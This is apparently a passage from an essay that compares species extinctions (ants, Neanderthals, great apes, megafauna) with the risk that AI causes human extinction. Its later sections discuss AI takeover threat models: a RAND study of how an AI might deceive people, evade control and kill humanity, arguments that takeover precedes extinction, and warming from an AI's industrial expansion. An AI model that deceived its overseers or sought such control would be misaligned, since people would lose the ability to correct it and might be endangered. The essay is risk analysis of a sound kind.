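Global estimates have similar weaknesses. One puts the share of invertebrates lost since the start of the industrial age at 5 to 10%, but it relies heavily on figures for land snails. Another gives 7%, based on only 3,623 species that the IUCN had assessed at the time. The ant records don't rule out any of three possible losses among 14,000 species: fewer than 30 if ants fared as well as the dragonflies, about 150 if they fared like Australia's plants and vertebrates, and almost 1,000 if they were lost at the 7% rate.

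Counts of recorded extinctions are less alarming. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes work by Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Extinctions were relatively rare among arthropods, the group that includes insects, and peaked about a century ago. Those 912 species are less than 0.05% of the almost 2 million for which Saban and Wiens had data, but equal to about 0.6% of the roughly 163,000 whose extinction risk the IUCN had assessed. *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) notes that arthropods make up three-quarters of animal species and that biologists have barely studied them.

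Saban and Wiens also warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones. Most of the recorded losses were on islands, where rats, pigs and other introduced animals did much of the damage, but most species now under threat live on the mainland, where people are destroying their habitat. Past losses only weakly predict which groups are in danger today. So even a perfect count of the ants lost since 1500 would be an uncertain guide to the effects of another century of human building, and a worse guide to anything an AI might do.

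In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argue that steep falls in population, such as those reported among insects, matter more than whether a species has gone extinct. This is relevant to Branwen's side of the argument with jmh. Nine-tenths of all ants could die without any species being lost, but few people would want humanity to be in that position.

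### How much of the family tree would be left

Phylogenetic diversity, a measure of evolutionary history, is a middle option between counting species and checking whether any ant is left. Biologists draw a family's history as a tree, with the living species at the tips and the length of each branch showing how long it has existed. Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of all the branches. When a species dies out, the tree loses only the stretch of branch that no surviving species shares.

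In 1997 the biologists Sean Nee and Robert May wrote that, by this measure, about 80% of the tree of life could survive even if about 95% of species died out. They assumed that extinction is random, so each species has the same chance of surviving whether or not its relatives do. Biologists call this assumption a "field of bullets."

A simple example with 1,000 species in five groups of 200 shows how so much could survive. The groups separated 100 million years ago, and the species within each group separated only 200,000 years ago. The branches add up to about 700 million years. If 950 species die at random, each group will almost certainly keep a few members, which preserve its long branch. About 510 million years of the total would remain, or 73%. But if all 1,000 species had separated 100 million years ago, no two would share a branch, and losing 95% of the species would remove 95% of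 the total.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the tree. Nee and May used Kingman's coalescent, a model that geneticists devised to trace copies of a gene back to a common ancestor. It produces trees with a few very long branches near the root and very short ones at the tips. Most real trees look different, as Lambert and Steel point out in *Predicting the loss of phylogenetic diversity under non-stationary diversification models* (2013) and Mooers, Gascuel and colleagues in *Branch lengths on Yule trees and the expected loss of phylogenetic diversity* (2010). Real trees come closer to a pure-birth model, in which species keep splitting and none die out before the present. If a fraction p of the species in such a tree survives, the fraction of its evolutionary history that survives is −p ln(p)/(1 − p). With p = 0.05, that is about 16%, so losing 95% of species would destroy about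 84% of the history.

The difference is even greater for the imaginary ant family with 14 survivors out of 14,000. In Kingman's model, the total branch length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of species, and the 14 survivors would keep about 31% of it. In the pure-birth model they would keep less than 1%.

Extinction also tends to cluster among close relatives. They often live in similar places and share the same weaknesses, so whole branches can disappear together. Purvis, Agapow and colleagues (2000), in *Nonrandom Extinction and the Loss of Evolutionary History*, calculated that 120 more genera of birds and mammals were at risk than if threats fell at random. Some branches of the ant family are very small. About half of all ant species belong to one subfamily, Myrmicinae, whereas Paraponerinae has a single living species, the bullet ant of Central and South America, and would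 die out with it. Jouault, Swain and Sosiak (2026), in *Diversity-dependent effects probably influenced the diversification of species-rich crown ant subfamilies*, left Paraponerinae out of their analysis because it was so small.

Conservationists have good reason to care about evolutionary history, especially if they must choose which species to save. But a species with close relatives is just as extinct when it dies out as one without them. Even Nee and May's hopeful figure is for a case in which 19 of every 20 species die out.

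### The ants that died out long ago

The ant family has lost whole subfamilies. The oldest known ant lived about 113 million years ago in what is now Brazil. It was a hell ant, one of a group of hunters with upward-pointing jaws that worked like a trap, according to the Myrmecological News Blog's *‘Hell Ant’ fossil unearthed in museum collection becomes the oldest known ant*. *The first queen-worker association for Cretaceous Formicidae* lists ten genera and sixteen species of hell ants from amber in France, Canada and Myanmar. No hell ant fossils have been found from after the Cretaceous period, which ended 66 million years ago.

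Palaeontologists distinguish crown ants, the descendants of the last common ancestor of all living ants, from stem ants, which belong to branches that split off earlier. Every stem ant lineage has died out, including hell ants and a group nicknamed "iron-maiden ants". Someone who looked only at the family's survival over more than 100 million years would miss these extinctions. Hell ants left no living descendants and gained nothing from the thousands of crown ant species that came later.

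Jouault, Condamine and colleagues (2024), in *The Angiosperm Terrestrial Revolution buffered ants against extinction*, used about 24,000 fossil records to test whether competition from crown ants caused the decline of stem ants. In the Late Cretaceous, ants were dying out at nearly three times their usual rate, and most of the losses were among stem ants. If competition had been responsible, stem ants should have declined as crown ants became more diverse, but they found no such link. The two groups had also lived side by side for at least 20 million years. Ant fossils from the critical period are scarce, so the test could have missed a real effect.

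Researchers suspect that stem ants were too specialised. Flowering plants were replacing conifers and their relatives at the time, which changed the forests and probably the prey in them. Ants with jaws built for one kind of hunting may have been unable to switch to another. Crown ants seem to have benefited from the same change, because the new forests had deeper leaf litter and more places to nest. In *Testing tribe-specific macroevolutionary responses to palaeoenvironmental changes in ants* (2026), Campana, Jouault and colleagues have since compared 22 possible explanations for the growth of 30 groups of ants and found that flowering plants were not the only cause.

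It is also unclear how many stem ants were left when the asteroid struck at the end of the Cretaceous. *Beauty or the Beast?* puts their final extinction at about that time, whereas Jouault and colleagues think most had already died out. Several lines of crown ants certainly survived. The impact affected the whole planet, so here the family's survival is evidence that some small insects, many of them nesting underground, can withstand long darkness and cold. It is little help in judging whether a large animal that depends on yearly harvests could do the same.

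## Humanity's own relatives: apes, extinct humans and other mammals

The human counterpart of the ant family is Hominidae, the great apes, which has eight living species: humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, two gorillas and three orangutans. All seven nonhuman species are at risk of extinction, mainly because of humans, and every other species of human has died out. Yet the family has existed for well over ten million years, so it is doing fine by the standard that critics of the anthill story apply to ants.

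### The other humans

*Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, when at least five other kinds of human were alive. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and Denisovans farther east. *Homo erectus* lived on Java, *Homo naledi* in southern Africa, and the metre-tall *Homo floresiensis*, or its ancestors, on the Indonesian island of Flores. By about 40,000 years ago, nearly all of them had died out.

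Nobody knows how many of these species *Homo sapiens* wiped out, and it could be anything from none to most of them. The last known *Homo erectus* on Java died more than 100,000 years ago, probably before our species arrived. All the known bones of *Homo naledi* come from one cave system, so they are weak evidence of when the species died out. *Homo floresiensis* disappears from the record about 50,000 years ago, around the time *Homo sapiens* reached the region, but there is no direct evidence that the two met.

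Neanderthals left much more evidence. They lived in Eurasia for some 350,000 years before disappearing, probably between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* had spread across the region only a few thousand years earlier. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap. The Neanderthals may have been too few to last, their environment may have changed, *Homo sapiens* may have outcompeted them for food and land, or the two species may have interbred until the larger population absorbed the smaller.

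A changing climate doesn't explain very well when Neanderthals disappeared. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates how much land had a climate that suited them, and finds that the area was shrinking before they disappeared. But it had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. The obvious difference the last time was the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* even describes suitable land as stable or growing while Neanderthal numbers fell, perhaps because the remaining groups were cut off from one another in places such as Iberia.

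The Neanderthals were vulnerable despite their wide range. There were probably only a few thousand of them, spread from Spain to Siberia. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) reports that those in Europe were genetically very similar, because most came from a line that had spread from south-western France after about 65,000 years ago. The passenger pigeon also had a wide range and, unlike the Neanderthals, numbered in the billions, but it still died out.

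Amadei and colleagues built a mathematical model of how *Homo sapiens* could have absorbed the Neanderthals. Each Neanderthal band stays the same size, and a few *Homo sapiens* occasionally join it and have children with its members. The model assumes that neither species has an advantage and that no disaster strikes. As a simplified example, if newcomers make up 0.5% of a band's parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of its genes is multiplied by 0.995 each time. With 25-year generations, about 13% would be left after 10,000 years and 0.2% after 30,000. The full model also gives almost complete replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

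Absorption could therefore have ended the Neanderthals, but there are reasons to doubt that it did so alone. The main overlap in Europe lasted only about 5,000 years, so the mixing would have had to begin much earlier. There is genetic evidence of some mixing more than 200,000 years ago. But in 2018, Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues published the genomes of five late Neanderthals and found no sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors in any of them.

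We know that modern humans and Neanderthals sometimes interbred because people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces of that DNA. People can't have children with an AI, so humanity could not partly survive through mixed descendants as Neanderthals did.

*Homo sapiens* probably helped cause the Neanderthals' extinction, perhaps mainly by taking the land and game they needed. If so, their extinction is closer to the warning about AI than anything that has happened to an ant, because a clever and widespread species died out after a more capable one moved in. But this is a single, uncertain case.

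### The living apes

All three orangutan species are Critically Endangered, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). So is the western gorilla. Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) lists the eastern gorilla as Endangered, although other recent accounts still list it as Critically Endangered. Chimpanzees and bonobos are Endangered, as DW reported in 2016. The gibbons are a closely related family of 20 species in the forests of Asia. Mongabay's *International Gibbon Day* (2026) reports that deforestation, hunting and the trade in baby gibbons as pets threaten them.

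That leaves humans as the only one of the 28 living ape species not at risk. Carlo Rondinini, a member of the Red List committee, made the same point about the great apes to HuffPost in 2016. Other primates are somewhat better off. In 2017 Alejandro Estrada and colleagues estimated that about 60% of all primate species were threatened, compared with roughly a quarter of mammals.

The rarest great ape is the Tapanuli orangutan, which lives in a small part of Sumatra and numbers fewer than 800. In November 2025, heavy rain from a cyclone set off landslides there that killed an estimated 58 of the apes, about 7% of the species, according to TerraDaily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape*.

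The smaller of two populations is not always the more endangered. The eastern gorilla has two subspecies, mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, illegal miners moved into protected forests during years of war and ate thousands of Grauer's gorillas. Gorilla Journal's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* reports that their population has fallen 77% since 1994, to about 3,800, though a later estimate is 6,800. Mountain gorillas are rarer, with 1,063 at the last full count, but hunters do not target them for meat and their numbers are growing. In 2018 the IUCN lowered their status to Endangered, while Grauer's gorillas stayed Critically Endangered.

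Mountain gorillas also bring in money. In Uganda, nearby communities get a share of what tourists pay to see them, and Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that an official partly credits this for the population's growth. So two groups of the same species, living in the same region beside a far more capable species, have fared very differently because of what people wanted from them.

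None of the seven great ape species has died out since people began keeping records, but counting only extinctions misses the danger orangutans face. Estimating a useful extinction rate requires data on more species over a longer period.

### A rate for species that meet a more capable one

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, is a rough attempt to find a base rate for human extinction. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and Freitas-Groff was concerned with the superhuman kind. A base rate is the share of past cases that ended in a certain way, and the set of past cases is called a reference class. For his base rate, he used the share of existing species that die out when a far more capable one appears.

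Most of Freitas-Groff's cases concern megafauna, usually defined as animals heavier than about 44 kg. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many others died out after humans reached their continents. He also included the share of mammal species that might go extinct within 100 years, based on their current status.

He then took into account that other clever animals had evolved without, as far as he knew, wiping out any species. If humans caused the loss of half the large species and the other seven great ape species caused none, the average loss per great ape species is one-eighth of 50%, or 6.25%. He made the same calculation for about 450 primate species.

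| Case | Humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animal species lost after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species lost after humans arrived | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.076% |
| All mammal species, projected losses within 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |

The highest figure, 67%, is for genera of large animals rather than species. Other cases concern birds on islands where people had introduced mammals. These cases are relevant to superintelligence because rats and cats can do things that the local birds have never had to deal with. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters did not raise it, which gives the lowest figure Freitas-Groff used, zero.

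Freitas-Groff began with equal weights, reduced them for cases that largely repeated one another, and adjusted some by judgement. He also allowed for the possibility that an AI would take as long as humans did, and so cause practically no extinctions in its first 50 years. The results for those 50 years range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. A more detailed part of the same document gives the means as 8.24% and 0.907%, so these figures are only approximate.

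### Why the two averages are so far apart

An arithmetic mean adds the figures and divides by how many there are, so a few high ones dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small figures can pull it down far. Freitas-Groff applied the geometric mean to odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

In the top row of the table, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%. Their odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. The geometric mean of those odds, the cube root of their product, is 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest figure.

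Much of the difference between the two averages therefore depends on whether the calculation includes lemurs and gorillas. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Freitas-Groff cites, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A moderate advantage in intelligence seems to give a species little power over others. People who warn about superintelligence expect a much bigger gap, so the column for humans, with figures from 16% to 50%, matters most for them. Someone who expects AI to be only slightly more able than people has a better reason to include the other apes in the average.

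The human column has its own bias, because two of its three rows leave out small animals. In 2020 Tobias Andermann and colleagues counted 351 mammal species that had died out in the past 126,000 years, about 6% of all the mammal species known from that time. Some of those extinctions, and some of the megafauna extinctions, may have had nothing to do with people, since the climate was changing too.

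### The reference-class problem

Humans have driven to extinction up to half of all large animal species, perhaps 6% of mammal species, no recorded ant species and, so far, none of the living great apes. Humanity resembles each of these groups in some way, so it is unclear which group's extinction rate we should use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. An insurer faces this problem when a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons applies for life insurance, because 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates.

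In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is hard to do for humanity, because the cases most like ours have the least reliable statistics. A narrow class might be sociable tool-users with large brains who met a more capable species. It would contain the other human species and almost nothing else, and we do not know why most of them died out. The class of all mammals has thousands of species, but most are rodents and bats, which are much less like us.

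In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. His remedy was to treat conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing given another, as basic. On this view, 50% is roughly the chance of extinction given that a species was large, and 6% is the chance given that it was a mammal, so the two figures do not conflict. Neither is the chance for humanity until someone explains why being large, or being a mammal, should matter.

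The choice can greatly change the answer. Freitas-Groff also looked at other suggested threats to humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, and got an arithmetic mean of 0.0054% over 50 years, less than a thousandth of the figure from species. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about one every 50 years, but none came close to killing everyone.

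Critics complain of "reference-class tennis," in which each side responds with a class that supports its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That is fair, but his weights still depend largely on judgement. We can do a bit better by asking why some animals died out and others did not, and whether the same causes would apply to people facing an AI.

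### Why large animals died and mice did not

The megafauna's 50% may not apply to humans, even though we are large animals by the 44 kg standard, because size may not have been what killed them. Christopher Johnson found in 2002 that slow-breeding mammals were much more likely to die out in these extinctions, whatever their size. Large animals suffered most because they usually breed slowly. The slow breeders that survived tended to live in trees or thick forest, or to be active at night, so hunters would have met them less often.

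Suppose a herd of 100,000 elephants would grow by 5% a year without hunting, but hunters kill 7% of it each year. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year and falls to 100 in about 340 years. No generation of hunters would see a sudden collapse or need to intend one. Rabbits can lose the same share every year without declining.

Humans breed slowly, as the megafauna did, but this matters mainly when the killing goes on for generations. If a superintelligence acted within a few years, people could not replace their losses in time even if they bred much faster. If it then left them alone, a few thousand survivors could slowly recover. An AI would also have no reason to hunt people for meat. Slow breeding and hunting, two of the main reasons for the megafauna's high death rate, therefore apply poorly to humans facing an AI.

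Competition carries over better to humans and AIs, which would both want electricity, land and metals. In the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, kpurens argues that humans did the most harm to the large mammals that competed with them directly or indirectly. Neanderthals fit this pattern, since they hunted many of the same animals as *Homo sapiens*, but ants do not compete with people for much.

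In 2023 the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues replied that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply what it needs. They conceded that this could change if machines took over everything from mining to chip-making. So the comparison with Neanderthals is weak as long as people can cut off AI's supplies, but it becomes stronger as AI depends less on human labour.

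kpurens also finds some hope in Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans and fewer species died out, and suggests that people could likewise adapt as AI develops. But African animals had perhaps two million years to adapt to human hunters, and they did so through natural selection, as hunters killed those that were too slow or too trusting. People would have to adapt through planning and politics, which are much faster than evolution but may still be slower than AI development.

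People may also wipe out a species because they see it as a threat. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, which farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. People also wiped out wolves in Britain, though wolves survive in many other countries. Humans could threaten an AI by trying to switch it off or by building a rival, and ants can't do anything like that. Still, people tolerate tigers in reserves, where they can do little damage. A superintelligence might likewise settle for disarming people, especially if it had a reason to keep them.

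Of these causes, competition and being a threat seem the most relevant to AI, but nobody has a good extinction rate for either. The megafauna figure mixes them with hunting and slow breeding, and the figure for all mammals includes thousands of species that neither competed with humans nor threatened them.

### People are making the AI

People choose how to train an AI, what to reward and whether to release it, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. Freitas-Groff accepts that this difference could make the rates from animals too high. But he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because a superintelligence might be far more capable than humans were when they met the megafauna, and might improve itself.

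The objection matters most for whether an AI will care about people, and much less for what will happen if it does not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that its makers give it enough concern for people to keep them safe, and a 50% chance that an AI without such concern would wipe them out. The risk of extinction is then 20% of 50%, or 10%. The animal record can help estimate only the 50%, and may lead to too low a figure, because humans have never been wholly indifferent to other species. Mountain gorillas, for example, would probably be worse off if humans had been.

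People did shape the character of one animal, the dog. Over thousands of years they turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones they liked, and most dogs are good company. But the breeders were always more powerful than the dogs, so they could put down a vicious one and try again, while the makers of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

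## Humanity itself: one species, connected and dispersed

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, probably more than there ever were passenger pigeons. They live permanently on every continent except Antarctica, from the Arctic coast of Greenland to a gold-mining town in Peru more than 5,000 metres above sea level. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that anything that ended humanity would have to kill nearly everyone in all these environments and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn how to respond in time.

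Humanity has so far survived every natural hazard. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. But a genus can survive while most of its species die out, as *Homo* has. When they used the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, which is about a tenth as long, the upper limit was ten times as high. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, also cautions that natural hazards might do more damage now because modern civilisation has its own weaknesses.

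### Close relatives with long supply lines

Two copies of the human genome differ at about one letter in 1,000, an eighth of the figure for passenger pigeons. With a human mutation rate of about one in 80 million per generation, the formula 4Nμ from the chapter on Fiji's ants gives an effective population size of only 20,000. This number is so low because humans were scarce for most of their history, and the population grew to 8 billion too recently to have built up much more variation.

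Most human genetic variation is present in every large population. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that about 85% of it was between members of the same population, and later studies with far more data gave similar figures. If only the people of one country survived, they would still carry most of humanity's common variants, which would help their descendants adapt. But people also share the same weaknesses. Air that nobody in Lima can breathe will also kill people in Lagos, and there is no second human species that might tolerate it.

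Most people also depend on food from far away. Pekka Kinnunen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that less than a third of the world's population could get its staple crops from within 100 km of home. Roughly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. The grain in storage at the end of a season would last about four months. So a long failure of power stations, ports and factories could starve billions of people even if farmland were undamaged.

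Perhaps two billion people live on small farms, and many of them grow much of what they eat. Most still buy some of their food, seed, fertiliser or tools. They would suffer if trade stopped, but many would have a better chance of surviving than people in cities.

People on remote islands depend on trade as well, but they can sometimes keep a danger out. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of American Samoa, roughly 100 km away, kept ships out, and nobody there died of it. Distance doesn't help when the danger starts on the island. In 1961 a volcano erupted beside the only village on Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, and ships took all 260 or so islanders to safety. Most of them went home two years later.

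The people least tied to the world economy are those who refuse contact with outsiders. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, counts at least 196 such peoples or groups in ten countries, 187 of them in the Amazon (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, numbers about 750, so all 196 together must have fewer than 150,000 members. They know outsiders exist and choose to avoid them, often because of what happened to their ancestors.

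Isolated groups can cope with disasters that devastate their neighbours. The Sentinelese live alone on an island in the Indian Ocean about the size of Manhattan. After the tsunami of December 2004, which killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, the Indian coast guard sent a helicopter to check on them. The crew saw no sign that anyone had been hurt, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at the helicopter.

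Isolation also leaves these peoples without resistance to common diseases. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people. Survival International expects more than 90 of the 196 groups to disappear within ten years unless outsiders stop logging, mining and otherwise taking over their land. Government-backed projects, including dams, endanger at least 28 groups in Brazil. A dam can destroy a people of a few hundred with one territory, as it did the ants in Hawking's valley, even though its builders are also human and may well know that people live there. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, mining companies knew about the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years but kept digging up their forest.

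### How many survivors are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that is likely to last. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to a 1981 paper by the ecologist Mark Shaffer. Shaffer's standard was a 99% chance that an isolated population would still exist after 1,000 years, despite natural catastrophes and random changes in births, deaths, genes and the environment. He admitted that both numbers were arbitrary. Biologists now more often use a 95% chance over 50 to 100 years, a standard that a much smaller population can meet.

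A rule of thumb from 1980 recommends an effective population size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough variation to adapt in the long term. Some geneticists want to double both numbers, while others think the original ones are good enough. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* found that the otters of England and Wales have an effective size below 500, although they have been spreading. Flather and colleagues point out that these thresholds are targets for genetic diversity and have little direct connection to extinction risk.

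Traill, Brook and colleagues reviewed several decades of estimates in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* and concluded that a species needs thousands of individuals rather than hundreds. They recommended at least 5,000 adults. Flather and colleagues reanalysed the data on 102 vertebrate species from one of the supporting studies and calculated how uncertain each estimate was. The plausible values ran from 425 animals for one species to 54,712 for another, and 5,000 was outside the plausible range for 60% of the species. Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues replied in *Minimum viable population size* that they had never claimed a universal threshold existed. The two sides still disagree about whether a rough target is better than none when nobody has good data on a species.

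The estimates for humans vary even more, and many come from people planning voyages to other stars. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews the options for a spacecraft whose passengers would travel for centuries. Co-author Cameron Smith, an anthropologist, had earlier calculated that several tens of thousands of people should set out. Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist and also a co-author, had run a simulation with Camille Beluffi in which about 98 people were enough. Smith allowed for a disaster on the way and for the random loss of genetic variants, while Marin and Beluffi assumed that the crew would follow strict rules about who had children with whom. Refugees from a catastrophe would be unlikely to follow such rules, so Smith's assumptions fit their situation better.

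A settlement needs enough people to do the work as well as enough genetic diversity. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* notes that Marin and Beluffi did not consider whether so few people could do all the necessary work. On Earth, where people can breathe the air and grow food in the soil, a small group can survive with far fewer skills. Nine mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and 18 Polynesians settled Pitcairn Island in 1790. Most of the men were dead within ten years, largely because they killed one another, but by 1856 the island had almost 200 people.

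Small groups do not always last. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its population of several thousand survived without any known contact with other people. A smaller population on Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, seems to have died out about 4,500 years ago. Archaeologists can only guess its size, but a few hundred people is plausible.

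The Tasmanians had been numerous enough to survive thousands of years of droughts and bad luck before British colonists arrived in 1803. Within about 30 years, violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal population, and the colonial government exiled nearly all of the remaining 200 or so to Flinders Island. Thousands of Tasmanians today descend from the survivors. Flather and colleagues note that, in theory, a population's size makes little difference when its decline is fast and continuous. A minimum viable population is therefore useful only once the cause of a catastrophe no longer threatens the survivors.

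### Two hundred groups

Suppose a catastrophe leaves people in m groups with no contact between them, and each group independently has the same probability p of dying out. As with the species in the ant family, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p<sup>m</sup>. With 200 groups and a 90% risk to each, the chance that all die out is less than one in a billion. If the risk to each is 99.9%, that chance rises to 82%.

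The formula treats every group as able to rebuild the population, but many real groups are too small to last alone. If only 20 of the 200 are large enough, m is 20. The risks would also not be fully independent. If there is also a probability c that a common cause kills everyone, the chance of survival is (1 − c)(1 − p<sup>m</sup>), which cannot exceed 1 − c.

| Risk to each group | 200 viable groups | 20 viable groups | 200 viable groups and a 50% chance of a cause that kills everyone |
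|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically 100% | 88% | 50% |
| 99% | 87% | 18% | 43% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2% | 9% |

Even a million groups could not raise the figures in the last column above 50%.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez used this kind of reasoning to study whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. According to *Population After a Catastrophe*, she thinks at least one viable group would probably survive the following decades even if more than 90% of people died. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report that by her analysis as few as 300 survivors might restore the population.

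Rodriguez did not estimate how likely the catastrophes themselves were, and she called the work a first step. Her question suits a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which the survivors face cold, hunger and conflict with one another. But an AI that had brought civilisation down might still be active, and what it did next could threaten all the surviving groups at once.

### RAND tests the idea that people are too spread out

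In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed".

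The team then tried to prove itself wrong by examining three ways an AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. It asked only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to, and it did not count a collapse that left survivors.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too scattered. It could not rule out extinction by pathogens, although isolated communities would be a serious obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that deliberate interference with the climate was a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what part AI would play. Being spread out therefore protected people most against weapons that strike particular places and least against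 a change to the atmosphere they all share.

Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if the survivors were scattered at random, a town of 50,000 would have about five. Most would have to travel a long way, without train service, to form a group large enough to last. The full study adds that a population that had survived one catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next, and that someone trying to cause extinction might combine several methods.

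The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up to avoid such an uncertain danger. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic monitoring and limits on greenhouse gases.

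Three of the four requirements concern what the AI can do, so they offer less protection as AI improves. On the climate route, the main protection left is that people would notice the work and stop it, which a superintelligence might be able to prevent.

The study is also narrow. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of ways in which all or almost all humans could die. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues at RAND instead derive three indicators of risk from the models ecologists use for populations and ecosystems.

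### Control first, extinction later

Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. If that held for every kind of AI, it would refute the main lesson of Hawking's dam, that indifference can be enough to destroy the ants. But Vermeer's team imagined an AI that had to work in secret while people were still in charge, whereas Hawking's engineer works in the open because the ants can't stop him.

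The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control this way would then have as long as it needed to cause extinction, if that were its goal. One reader replied that this changed the subject, since RAND had chosen to study ways of killing everyone.

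Both are right, because taking control and causing extinction are different events, and the first makes the second much easier. The Dutch case also shows that survival under occupation depends heavily on what the conqueror wants. Most Dutch people survived, and Germany used their labour and industry. But the occupiers wanted to kill the country's Jews, and they murdered about three-quarters of them.

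AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably spare people in remote places, but argues that an AI in control of the world would be more like a new industrial civilisation than a disaster. A bomb destroys what is within its blast radius and an epidemic can run out of people to infect, but an industry can keep growing until it runs short of matter or energy. On this view, what the AI did to the planet would kill people in the Amazon even if it never looked for them.

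Heat from machines is one way this could happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI built fusion plants, or brought in power from space, until its machines gave off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Its energy use would then be about 600 times what people use now, which is a little over nine doublings. A simple calculation, which ignores changes in cloud, ice and water vapour, gives a warming of about 7°C. After a little over three more doublings, the machines would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and the warming would be more than 50°C.

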